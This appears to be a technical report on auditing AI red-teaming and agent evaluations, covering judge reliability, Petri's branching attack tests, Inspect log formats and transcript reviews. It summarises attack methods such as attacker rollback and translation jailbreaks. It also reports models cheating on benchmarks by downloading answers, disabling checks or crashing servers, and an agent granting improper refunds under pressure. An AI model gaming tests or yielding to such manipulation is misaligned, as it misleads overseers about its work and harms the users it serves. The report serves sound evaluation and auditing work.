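In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing a model by attacking it, to see where researchers get their definitions of harm. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the evaluator model (some papers combined approaches). In many of these papers, the only definition of success is built into a judge prompt or a classifier's training data, so an auditor who cannot see that prompt or data does not know what the rate measures.

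The team then ran two attacks on two Llama models with 520 requests and gave all 2,080 responses to eight evaluators. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judge prompts. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 responses from the GCG attack, using a written criterion set in advance, and found 48 successes. The table gives the GCG results for six of the eight evaluators.

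| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
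| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), but nearly all of those were failed attacks. The evaluators split on the other 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes.

A paper could have concluded that Llama 2 was the weaker model if it used only the HarmBench classifier, or that Llama 3 was if it used only OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two. The classifier missed 14 successful responses from Llama 3 to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool, which does not see the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had labeled unsuccessful, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

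None of the eight evaluators had a false-alarm rate as low as the 0.5% assumed earlier. The HarmBench classifier came closest, with six false alarms among the 992 responses that the annotator considered failures, or 0.6%. OpenAI Moderation had 45, or 4.5%. At that rate, fifty independent attempts would produce a false success for about 90% of requests. The real figure would be lower because OpenAI Moderation's errors clustered on certain subjects, but a tester still could not safely use it to score a fifty-attempt test.

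The large difference between the two attacks held under all eight evaluators, with the second attack's success rate 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG's. Judge error matters most for low success rates, which are the rates that developers of well-defended models report.

Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger disagreement. When attackers translated requests into less widely spoken languages, the success rate was 96.0% using a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% using a classifier, and 2.7% using Qwen3-30B as the judge. The team read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses neither refused nor helped, so whether they count as successes depends on the definition. Few people who read "96% attack success rate" would expect it to include them.

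### Cutoffs, settings and what the judge saw

Many judges give a score, and the tester chooses the cutoff for counting it as a success. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one judge's scores on a 1–5 scale produced a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Published work uses both cutoffs. With another judge, which used a 0–10 scale, the success rate ranged only from 5.6% to 6.2%, because most scores were close to one end or the other. An auditor can try other cutoffs in minutes, but only if the tester saved the raw scores and not just the successes and failures.

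Some scores combine several ratings. Qwen3-30B rated each response for refusal (r, 0 or 1), specificity (s, 1 to 5) and convincingness (c, 1 to 5), and the published scoring method combines them as

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

with success defined as z above 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues note that the thesis on which their paper draws left out the rescaling from 1–5 to 0–1. The omission could change verdicts. A response rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but someone who simply divided the two ratings by their maximum total of 10 would get 0.6 and count a success. With the component ratings and the scoring code, an auditor could tell which calculation produced the published rate.

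The judge's randomness also affects the measured success rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran a judge model ten times on the same attack results and counted a success only if all ten verdicts agreed. Across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. With the judge's temperature at zero, the repeated verdicts did not change. The samples were small, but the pattern gives an auditor reason to ask for the judge's temperature and a record of every judge call. Without these, a tester could rerun the judge after an unwelcome verdict and keep the second result.

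The record of each judge call must also include the exact input the judge received. Wan and colleagues disclosed that they left the official template's list of hazard categories out of their Llama Guard 3 prompt and gave the HarmBench classifier only the first 1,500 characters of each response. Truncation could make a judge miss harmful content late in a long response, and if the truncation were undisclosed, an auditor who rescored the full response would then get a different verdict without knowing why.

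### Validating a judge with human labels

In the table above, the 1–5 judge and the human annotator each flagged 48 responses, but the judge missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms. An auditor needs the label for each response because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

Suppose a share r of responses truly succeeds. The rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

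where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time under attack. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet reports an average of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of the successes and flags 16% of the failures on the first system, and catches 90% and flags 30% on the second. A general accuracy figure for a judge is therefore weak support for a comparison, and the labels should come from the same target and attack as the claim.

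*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends that papers report a judge's precision and recall (also called TPR). On 596 human-labeled responses, a dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose models had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst one missed 94% of the successful attacks.

A judge's precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. If half of those 596 responses were harmful, the classifier's figures imply that it flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and a target that complied 1% of the time, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. A tester who applies a judge's published precision to a well-defended target may overstate the true precision by a factor of more than ten.

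Agreement among several judge models is not a substitute for human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Those judges were 2024 models, and a current frontier model may do much better, but the tester has to show this on the responses being judged. The same caution applies to the panel of judge models that Franco used.

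Human reviewers should label some of the responses the judge rejected as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only responses that an initial judge had flagged, so its labels exclude any successes that judge missed. In the 200-request example, the 188 failed requests produced 9,400 responses. If reviewers read 300 of these at random and find no missed successes, the 3/n rule still allows a miss rate of up to 1%, or about 94 responses, which could greatly change the result. Reviewers should find misses faster if they also read the highest-scoring rejected responses, though they need the raw scores to do this.

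The tester also needs to record who assigned the labels, what instructions they followed, and how the sample was chosen. Wan and colleagues relied on one annotator and treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. Their criterion was stricter for some subjects than others. Steps for weapons or hacking counted even if they would not work, but fake news counted only if it could cause harm, which ruled out obvious jokes. They also note that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether code would run, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

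Even with perfect labelling, an attack success rate is misleading if the requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests that the creators of an earlier benchmark said violated OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. The tester should therefore keep the version of the policy that applied at the time alongside the requests.

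### Choosing which result to report

A published attack success rate depends on which responses are counted. In the PAIR attack run by Nguyen and colleagues, the target could produce nine responses per request, but only the three final revisions were candidates for the reported result, so a success in an earlier round could go uncounted. The three evaluators also used different selection rules. The phrase list counted a request as a success if any candidate passed, the classifier judged one candidate chosen by a separate scorer, and Qwen3-30B used the highest score it gave any candidate. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their source does not fully specify which responses each evaluator received, so some of the disagreement between the evaluators may come from how responses were selected.

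Testers also choose between whole runs. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attack's best single configuration failed on some requests that its other configurations could break. A reported success rate from one configuration therefore understates what an attacker could achieve by trying them all.

Chance also distorts success rates. Suppose a tester tries ten versions of an attacker on the 200 requests, and each has a true success rate of 6%. The number of successes per run will vary around 12, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. If the runs are independent, the highest of the ten counts will be about 17 on average and the lowest about 7. A researcher promoting a new attack has a reason to publish the highest count, and a developer promoting a safe model has a reason to publish the lowest, though each would be reporting a real run accurately.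 An auditor can recognise this selection only if the tester logged all ten runs. Preferably, the tester also recorded beforehand which run would count.

### Records for checking a success rate

Nguyen and colleagues end with a "Minimum Record for Reproduction", which asks testers to keep each prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries, and judge outputs the software could not interpret. They do not claim to have all of these records, and they say their experiments do not document saved attempt histories for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. They warn that problems with a success rate are often impossible to correct afterwards "unless experimental data is logged at a very granular level".

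| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in order, including failures, errors and retries | Calculate the rate at smaller budgets and confirm that failed requests had all their attempts |
| Attempt budget, arrangement of searches and stopping rule | Decide whether two rates estimate the same thing |
| Attacker version and full prompts | See whether the attacker knew its budget or received the judge's scores |
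| All configurations tried, and the rule for selecting the reported attempt and run | Detect a best or worst result presented as typical |
| Version, settings and full prompt of every judge, and the exact text it received | Repeat the scoring and identify a judge that also guided the attack |
| Raw scores, scoring code and cutoff | Recalculate the rate with another cutoff |
| Human labels for individual responses, with instructions and sampling method | Estimate false alarms and missed successes for this target and attack |

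Wan and colleagues plan to release their responses, evaluator verdicts and human labels for research use. With those files, an outsider who disagrees with the annotator about fake news could relabel the responses and recalculate every error count in the study without querying either Llama model.

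## Recording a branching test: Petri and the Inspect log format

In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model improvises a scenario to probe another, and a third scores the result. The first model can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, so a single test may contain several conversations that share a beginning. Attempts often branch this way, which makes them harder to keep in order than attempts that simply follow one another.

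### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic developed Petri to test AI models for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates version 3.0.0 to 4 April 2026, and Meridian Labs had released version 3.0.9 by May.

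Each test starts from a seed instruction, a short text that describes a scenario and is unrelated to a random number generator's seed. Petri comes with more than 170 seed instructions, including 70 added in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Petri's documentation calls the model that receives the seed instruction the "auditor". This report calls it the attacker and reserves "auditor" for the outsider who checks the evaluation.

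One built-in seed instruction asks the attacker to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support irrational plans. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the attacker then writes a system prompt for the target, declares any tools the scenario needs and sends a first message as the user. After each reply, the attacker writes another message or makes up the result of a tool call. By default, this continues for up to 30 turns. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing numbered messages as evidence.

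Some of those dimensions rate the test rather than the target, such as whether the attacker set up a coherent scenario and whether the target recognised that it was being tested. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check these first, because the other scores mean little if the test itself failed.

In Petri's standard setup no real code runs, so a complete transcript contains everything the target received. The log must still show who wrote each part, because an optional setting lets the attacker write the opening words of the target's reply, and an auditor could otherwise blame the target for them. An add-on called Dish places the target in a real coding scaffold, which inserts details such as the working directory. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the attacker can rewrite these details before they reach the target. An auditor replaying the conversation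 would need the rewritten version.

### What the final branch leaves out

When the attacker rolls back a conversation, the target continues from the earlier point without the later messages, while the attacker keeps everything it has read. The manic-episode seed instruction tells the attacker to roll back "liberally" when the target declines or is lukewarm.

In Meridian Labs' example, the user has been up for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target warns the user, the attacker can roll back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The tree below extends that example with invented replies.

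```
Start: system prompt
│
├─ A   up for two days, savings, Nevada tonight  → target warns the user
│
├─ B   up for two days, Nevada tonight           → target suggests waiting
│
└─ C   spontaneous road trip                     → target plans the route
       │
       ├─ C1   user will also quit their job     → target advises against it
       │
       └─ C2   user will drive through the night → target adjusts the route
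               (final branch)
```

The target replied five times and pushed back in three of those replies. A log that keeps only the final branch contains the replies to C and C2, both helpful, so a reader would conclude that the target went along with the user at once. Conversely, if the attacker got what it wanted in C2, then rolled back and tried something more extreme, the final branch might contain a refusal and no record of the earlier success.

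Each new branch gives the attacker another attempt. Petri allows rollback by default and lets the attacker decide when to use it, so two conversations with the same turn limit can contain very different numbers of attempts. An auditor can count them only if the log includes the abandoned branches.

The log also has to show where each branch began. To replay the reply to C2, an auditor should send the target the system prompt, message C, the reply to C and then message C2. To understand why the attacker wrote C2, the auditor also needs A, B and C1, in the order they happened. An auditor working from a plain chronological list could easily include all the earlier messages when replaying C2, and the target would then know about the two days without sleep.

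Judges can also mistakenly assume that the target still had a message that was rolled back. Petri's judge reads all the branches as one sequence with the branch points marked. In a sample judgement in *Petri Concepts*, the target gets 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped with the softened request "despite flags in the original user message". If the attacker had rolled back past that message, the target no longer had it when it helped. An auditor could use the branch points to find this error and correct the score.

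Software versions affect how a log shows the branches. Petri runs on Inspect, a UK AISI framework. According to its changelog, Inspect added a dedicated branch event on 1 April 2026. The releases immediately before and after that one improved how Inspect identifies where a branch split off. Petri 3.0.9 then changed how the judge handles branches. An auditor who rescores an old log with a newer version may therefore give the judge different text, and should check the versions before attributing a changed score to the judge model.

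When a conversation outgrows the attacker's context window, the maximum text it can process at once, Petri by default shortens the earlier part. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* acknowledges that this reduces the transcript's fidelity somewhat. To explain a later message, an auditor needs both the original history and the shortened version the attacker was working from.

### The Inspect log, field by field

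Petri writes its results as Inspect logs. An Inspect log has a header, with the settings and overall results, followed by a list of samples. A sample records one run of one test item, such as a seed instruction in Petri or a harmful request in the 200-request example. If the tester repeats an item, each repetition (an "epoch") is a separate sample.

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the format's fields, none of which is for attempts. A tester who gives the attacker 50 attempts per request therefore has to mark where each attempt begins, or an auditor will have to work it out from the sequence of model calls. The table shows what Inspect records by default and what the tester should add for an adaptive test.

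| Part of the log | Recorded by default | The author should add |
|---|---|---|
| Task and code version | Task name, version and arguments; code commit; versions of installed packages | Any code changes made since the commit |
| Model settings | Name and settings of the attacker, target and judge; changes made during the run | Numerical precision and safeguards of a hosted model, or "unknown" |
| Samples | Input, final conversation, timing, token use, and any built-in limit that ended the sample | Attempt budget and the test's own stopping rule |
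| Events | Model calls, tool calls, scores and changes to stored state, in order | Attempt number, and the starting point of each branch in a custom scaffold |
| Model calls | Input and output; provider's request number; full raw exchange for the first five calls to each model and for errors | Raw exchange for every call; token probabilities |
| Tool calls | Arguments and results | Files and running programs that a tool changed |
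| Scores | Value, explanation and the judge's notes | Whether the attacker saw the score, and which attempt it belongs to |
| Errors | Error message, and events back to the last model call before it | Earlier attempts in a sample that failed and restarted |
| Later edits | Old and new values, time, author and reason | A copy of the original file, held by someone else |

Inspect records the Git commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. It also records whether the working copy was "dirty", meaning it had uncommitted changes. If so, an auditor who downloads that commit may not be reading the code that ran. Testers can avoid this by committing everything, including the attacker's prompts, before they start.

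Operators can change some settings during a run, such as token or time limits, so a sample may not have run under the launch settings. Inspect logs each change with its time and author. It also records fallbacks, in which a different model takes over a call. An auditor who looked only at the model name in the header could attribute another model's answer to the target.

For an adaptive test, the most useful part of the log is the list of events, which preserves their order. The test's author can add to this list through the "store", a shared memory for the scaffold. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* explains that Inspect automatically logs every change to the store as an event. If the scaffold writes the attempt number, branch and latest judge score to the store before each call, the log will therefore contain a dated record of the information available to the attacker.

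#### Raw model calls

Inspect logs the input and output of every model call in its own standard form, which can differ from the raw exchange, the text actually sent to and received from the provider. Since June 2026, for instance, Inspect has converted mid-conversation system messages into user messages inside a reminder tag before sending them to Claude models older than Opus 4.8. A target might well treat an instruction differently if it appears to come from the user.

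UK AISI's *Log Files* says that Inspect keeps only the first few raw exchanges because logging every call takes up storage. Those few are enough to check that the software formats messages correctly in a fixed test. In an adaptive test, the call an auditor most wants to see may come later, such as at attempt 31, so the tester should turn on full logging.

Since October 2026, Inspect has also logged the ID that the provider assigns to each request, including retries. An auditor could use these IDs to match each call against the log kept by the company hosting the target, which is a much stronger check than comparing totals. Inspect logs the IDs for several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for calls sent in batch mode.

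Even a complete log can be wrong if the logging software had a bug. Until 25 October 2026, an input logged by Inspect could change if a scaffold edited the message after the model had received it. Attack scaffolds that revise a prompt in place could have been affected. An auditor should check the logged Inspect package version and ask whether the scaffold edited messages in this way.

#### Failed and restarted samples

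Suppose the connection fails at attempt 30 of 50, and the tester has set Inspect to retry failed samples. Unless a saved checkpoint exists, the sample starts over. The final log contains the new conversation, the error, and the failed run's events from its last model call onward. The attacker has made up to 80 attempts on that request, but the log contains a full record of only 50. Under the decision rule for the 200-request claim, the 51st attempt contradicts the claim, and only the host's log would show it.

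Testers can prevent this by turning off automatic retries, or by having the scaffold write each attempt to a separate file as it happens. They should also keep the logs of interrupted runs. Retrying a whole evaluation creates a new file and keeps the old one, but Inspect's tool for running sets of evaluations has a clean-up option that deletes older interrupted logs.

A test can also make each attempt its own sample, since Inspect lets a test add samples while it is running. But one of the log-reading functions missed samples added this way until a fix on 28 October 2026. To an auditor using an older version, attempts could appear to be missing even though the file is complete.

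Unscored samples can also distort a result. If Petri's judge refuses to score a transcript, the software keeps it and records a refusal in place of the score. Inspect leaves unscored samples out of its averages. A judge may be most likely to refuse the most harmful transcripts, in which case the average would make the target look safer than it was. The header gives the number of scored and unscored samples for each scorer, so an auditor can check whether enough scores are missing to affect the average.

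#### Edits and rescoring

When someone uses Inspect's editing function to correct a score, label or note, the log keeps the old value and records who changed it, when and why. This helps honest testers, but the author's name is just text that the person making the edit types in. A tester can also open the file with other software and change anything without leaving a record. UK AISI warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

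In its security advice, UK AISI tells users to rescore only logs they trust, because rescoring can run code and use settings named in the log. An independent auditor is often checking a log because nobody has established that it can be trusted. The auditor should therefore supply the scoring code, after reading it, and run it on an isolated machine.

Inspect can also export a run's configuration from its log, which helps with a rerun but not with a replay.

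### Storing the history once

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole conversation each time. A log that stores the full input of every call therefore stores the first message over and over again. If each of n calls adds m tokens, the logged inputs total

m × n(n + 1) / 2

If 100 calls each add 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the logged inputs total 10.1 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, the logged inputs take up 40.4 megabytes, compared with 0.8 megabytes for the conversation. Doubling the number of calls would nearly quadruple the logged inputs' size.

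In *How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x*, Robert (2026) describes how a monitoring software company removes this repetition. For each message, its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. It saves each distinct message once and stores only a list of hashes for each call. When someone opens the log, the software rebuilds the original inputs exactly.

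Robert's figures come from a vendor and need some care. The post says a 50-turn run could take 160 megabytes without this method and 3.2 with it. That assumes all 50 calls were close to the longest input the model accepts. A conversation that grew steadily to that length would take about 82 megabytes without the method. The post also gives the typical saving as 20-fold in one place and five- to tenfold in another.

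Inspect version 0.3.206, released on 15 April 2026, began removing repeated messages by default and switched to a newer compression method called zstd. UK AISI reports that together these changes made logs of typical agent benchmarks ten times smaller, with much greater savings for longer tasks. This is well below the 50-fold reduction in the example above, probably because most runs are shorter than 100 calls and Inspect's older files were already compressed. Compression is also worth having on its own. Vercel's *Workflow SDK now compresses run and step payloads* gives an example in which zstd reduced the record of an AI workflow from 52 megabytes to 10.

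Neither step loses information, and testers can convert old logs to the new format. Removing images from a log also saves space, but it is permanent, and an auditor could no longer check an attack that hid its instructions in an image.

### What the log costs compared with the run

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations like the one above, with 100 calls each. Running all of Petri's built-in scenarios six times would produce about as many conversations, though they would be shorter by default. Prices vary between providers, so assume that storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte per month and that model input costs $1 per million tokens, or 10 cents per million for text the provider has cached from an earlier call.

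The models' input totals 10.1 billion tokens, of which 200 million are new and the rest repeated. This input costs about $1,190 with caching and $10,100 without. The models' output and the judge's work would cost extra. Petri's documentation gives no dollar figure for a full default run, but warns that it takes a few hours and involves "a non-trivial API spend".

With each message stored once, the text of all 1,000 conversations takes 0.8 gigabytes and costs $1.44 to keep for five years. If the log repeats the history with every call, five years of storage costs about $73. The cached input alone costs more than 800 times as much as storing the shorter version, so deleting the failed attempts saves almost no money.

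Other records are much larger. The table uses the same 1,000 conversations and storage price. It assumes that the models wrote a quarter of the text, or 50 million tokens.

| Record | Size | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text, each message once | 0.8 GB | $0.02 |
| Conversation text, history repeated with every call | 40 GB | $1.21 |
| Probability of each token the models chose | 0.2 GB | $0.01 |
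| Probabilities of all 150,000 tokens they could have chosen | 15,000 GB | $450 |
| Ten full copies of 1 GB of sandbox files per conversation | 10,000 GB | $300 |
| 185 MB of program memory after each of 100 turns | 18,500 GB | $555 |
| One copy of a model with 235 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 470 GB | $14 |

#### Token probabilities and model weights

Token probabilities take up a lot of space only if the tester keeps all of them. The check described earlier, in which an auditor feeds a recorded answer back into the model, needs only the probability of each chosen token, which takes less space than the text. However, some providers don't return any probabilities. In April 2026, Inspect added an option to request probabilities for the tokens of a prompt from models served with vLLM, a common program for running open models. The option is off by default. An auditor with the right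 weights could use it to obtain the probabilities for a recorded answer.

A model's weights take up a lot of storage, but one copy is enough for every test of that version. If the model is hosted, only the developer can keep the weights. Renting enough GPUs to run a model of this size would quickly cost more than $14.

#### Sandbox snapshots

Many agent tests, unlike standard Petri, let the target run real commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The transcript shows the commands and their printed output but may not show what they changed. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Crab* that 60% of the tool calls in one set of agent runs were shell commands. The logged line for a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script alters files, starts a program that keeps running or only prints a result.

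To measure how much of this state a transcript preserves, the team took 50 tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each one at a random point and tried to continue. With only the chat history restored, the agent completed 28% of the tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this to 34%. In a second version, which repeated the recorded actions instead of querying the model again, the success rate was 6% with only the chat history and 48% with the files as well. Restarting from the beginning succeeded every time. The experiment tested crash recovery, but an auditor who wants to replay an agent test from the middle faces the same problem.

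Saving everything takes time as well as storage. Wu and colleagues cite measurements showing that an agent's software used about 185 megabytes of memory at rest and sometimes more than 4 gigabytes while running tools. When they saved the full state after every turn on a machine with 96 sandboxes, tasks took up to 3.78 times as long. But more than 75% of turns changed nothing that later steps depended on. Their system detects those turns and skips saving after them, which reduced the data saved by up to 87% while still allowing every task to be recovered.

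Inspect can also take snapshots, but the feature and its defaults are designed for crash recovery. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, it is off by default, saves files but not the memory of running programs, and deletes the snapshots once the evaluation succeeds. A tester who wants them as evidence has to tell Inspect to keep them. If a snapshot fails, the test by default continues with only a warning, so the tester should also check that the snapshots exist.

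*Checkpointing & resume* describes the version used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The snapshots stay in storage until someone deletes them, and METR tells users that their total size will grow with the number of samples, the number of snapshots and the amount captured in each. Snapshots that store only the changes since the previous one would take much less space than the full copies in the table. For most claims, a tester could reasonably save the starting environment and a snapshot around each reported success.

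#### Time to read

Human reading costs far more than any of these records. The 1,000 conversations contain about 150 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 10,000 hours to read them, or about five years of full-time work, which would cost $500,000 at $50 an hour. Reading 20 conversations in full would take 200 hours and cost $10,000, several times the cached input cost of running all 1,000.

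Petri's judge shortens this work by writing a summary of each test and a list of highlights with links to the relevant messages. Meridian Labs intends the highlights to let a reader follow the test without opening the transcript. They are a sensible way to find the conversations most worth reading, but the same model also assigned the scores, so a message it overlooked when scoring may be missing from the highlights too. An auditor checking the judge should therefore pick some transcripts at random and read them in full, including abandoned branches.

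## Transcript reviews that changed the reading of a score

Reading transcripts is slow, but in several published cases it changed what a score meant. Most of these cases are agent tests, in which the target uses software tools to work on a task and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The same kinds of fault can occur when an attacker model writes the inputs, and an auditor would need similar records to find them.

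### 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles

In October 2025, UK AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each made ten attempts at 71 puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to hack into a system or take apart a program to find a secret string called a flag. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Models could submit any number of wrong flags. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once.

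The team first read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles. It then measured the length of every transcript and counted the message types and the tools called. It also searched a smaller set for stock phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, look through that set for messages with a particular meaning.

About 30% of model B4's transcripts were unusually long, at roughly 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The software treated each submitted refusal as a wrong guess and let the attempt continue.

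The pass rate counted these attempts as failures, although B4 had not tried to solve the puzzles. This was visible in the argument of the submit call, the text B4 typed into the tool. If the log had recorded only the tool's name and the verdict "incorrect", B4 would have looked like it kept trying and guessed badly.

UK AISI reports defects by model and gives no single rate for all 6,390 transcripts. A stock refusal appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Malformed tool calls were negligible, but the scaffold expected a tool call in every message, and B1, B2 and B3 each made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. On ten puzzles that no model solved, those three often declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. Token counts confirmed that two of developer A's models barely used their reasoning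 mode, although the team had set it to "high".

The effect of refusals on a best-of-ten score depends on how they are distributed across puzzles. If a model refuses three of its ten attempts at every puzzle, it still has seven tries at each. If it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the puzzles, it cannot score above 70%. An auditor therefore needs the refusals listed by puzzle and attempt.

A refusal by the attacker in an attack test is a fault, unlike a refusal by the target, which is a legitimate result. If the attacker declines to write a ransomware prompt and the scaffold forwards its apology to the target, the log will contain one more failed attempt and the target will look safer than it is. An auditor can find these cases by searching the attacker's messages for refusals.

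### An airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result is too little evidence for the conclusions people draw from it. A score may not accurately reflect what an agent can do, the ability may not carry over to real use, and a correct result may hide a dangerous step the agent took to reach it.

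The main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, looking up and changing bookings in a database while following a policy document. Another model plays the customer and replies to whatever the agent writes, so the test is adaptive.

The team measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k tries, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c_i of its n_i runs of task i, and there are T tasks, then

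pass^k = (1/T) × Σ_i [C(c_i, k) / C(n_i, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With k = 5 and five runs per task, one failure reduces a task's contribution to zero. An attack success rate works the other way, since one success in k attempts is enough.

The team looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. Two AI judges compared the transcripts with the policy and the answer key, and the team then checked each task by hand. It found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the answer key and the database had different dates of birth for the same person. In another, the simulated customer cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate.

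Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated their reliable performance by nearly half.

The correction raises the score from 20.8% of 50 tasks to 40.0% of 25, which is 10.4 tasks before and 10 after, so the agents almost never passed the 25 faulty tasks reliably. But the agents were not tested on repaired versions of those tasks, so nobody knows how they would have done on them. Removing tasks that nearly everyone fails also raises the average whether the tasks are faulty or just hard, so the corrected score depends on the manual check that identified the faults. A separate review by Amazon researchers gives that check some support. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same 25.

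The scores alone made some tasks look suspicious. To identify the faults, the team also needed the policy text, the answer key, the tool results and the instructions given to the simulated customer.

The transcripts also showed a difference between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This finding depended on a record of the order of messages and tool calls, because the team counted a breach only if it followed pressure from the customer.

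Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The last column of the table applies their division to an attack test.

| Part of the log | Contents | Equivalent in an attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, system prompts, tools, scaffold settings, starting state of the environment | Request list, attacker's instructions, target's system prompt and safeguards |
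| Execution | Reasoning, model outputs, tool calls, changes to the environment and errors at each step | Every attempt and reply in order, including abandoned branches |
| Outputs | Reason for stopping, final submission, and the grader's input, rubric and decision | Reason for stopping, the text the judge received, judge prompt, score |

The records an auditor needs depend on the claim. The execution record may be enough to show that an agent did something skilful in a run it failed. To decide whether an agent cheated, the auditor also needs the inputs, because they contain the rules.

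### Right answers obtained the wrong way

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes a search for cheating in old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. The percentages below are lower bounds on the share of all logs in which cheating produced a successful result.

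| Test | What the models did | Share of logs | Fields that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | GPT-5 and o3 found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | Commands and the text they returned |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | o3 looked up a newer version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% | Commands and the text they returned |
| SWE-bench Verified | o4-mini disabled a check or added code just to pass the tests | 0.2% | Edits to the code |
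| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Several models crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | Commands, and a description of the intended flaw |

Each of these runs passed its automatic grader. In one Cybench run described by CAISI, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found, which was identical to an honest answer.

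The first three rates are small enough to leave most scores almost unchanged. The CVE-Bench rate matters more because it is a share of all logs, not just successes. If a model passed 20% of its runs, and cheated to pass in 4.8% of all runs, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false.

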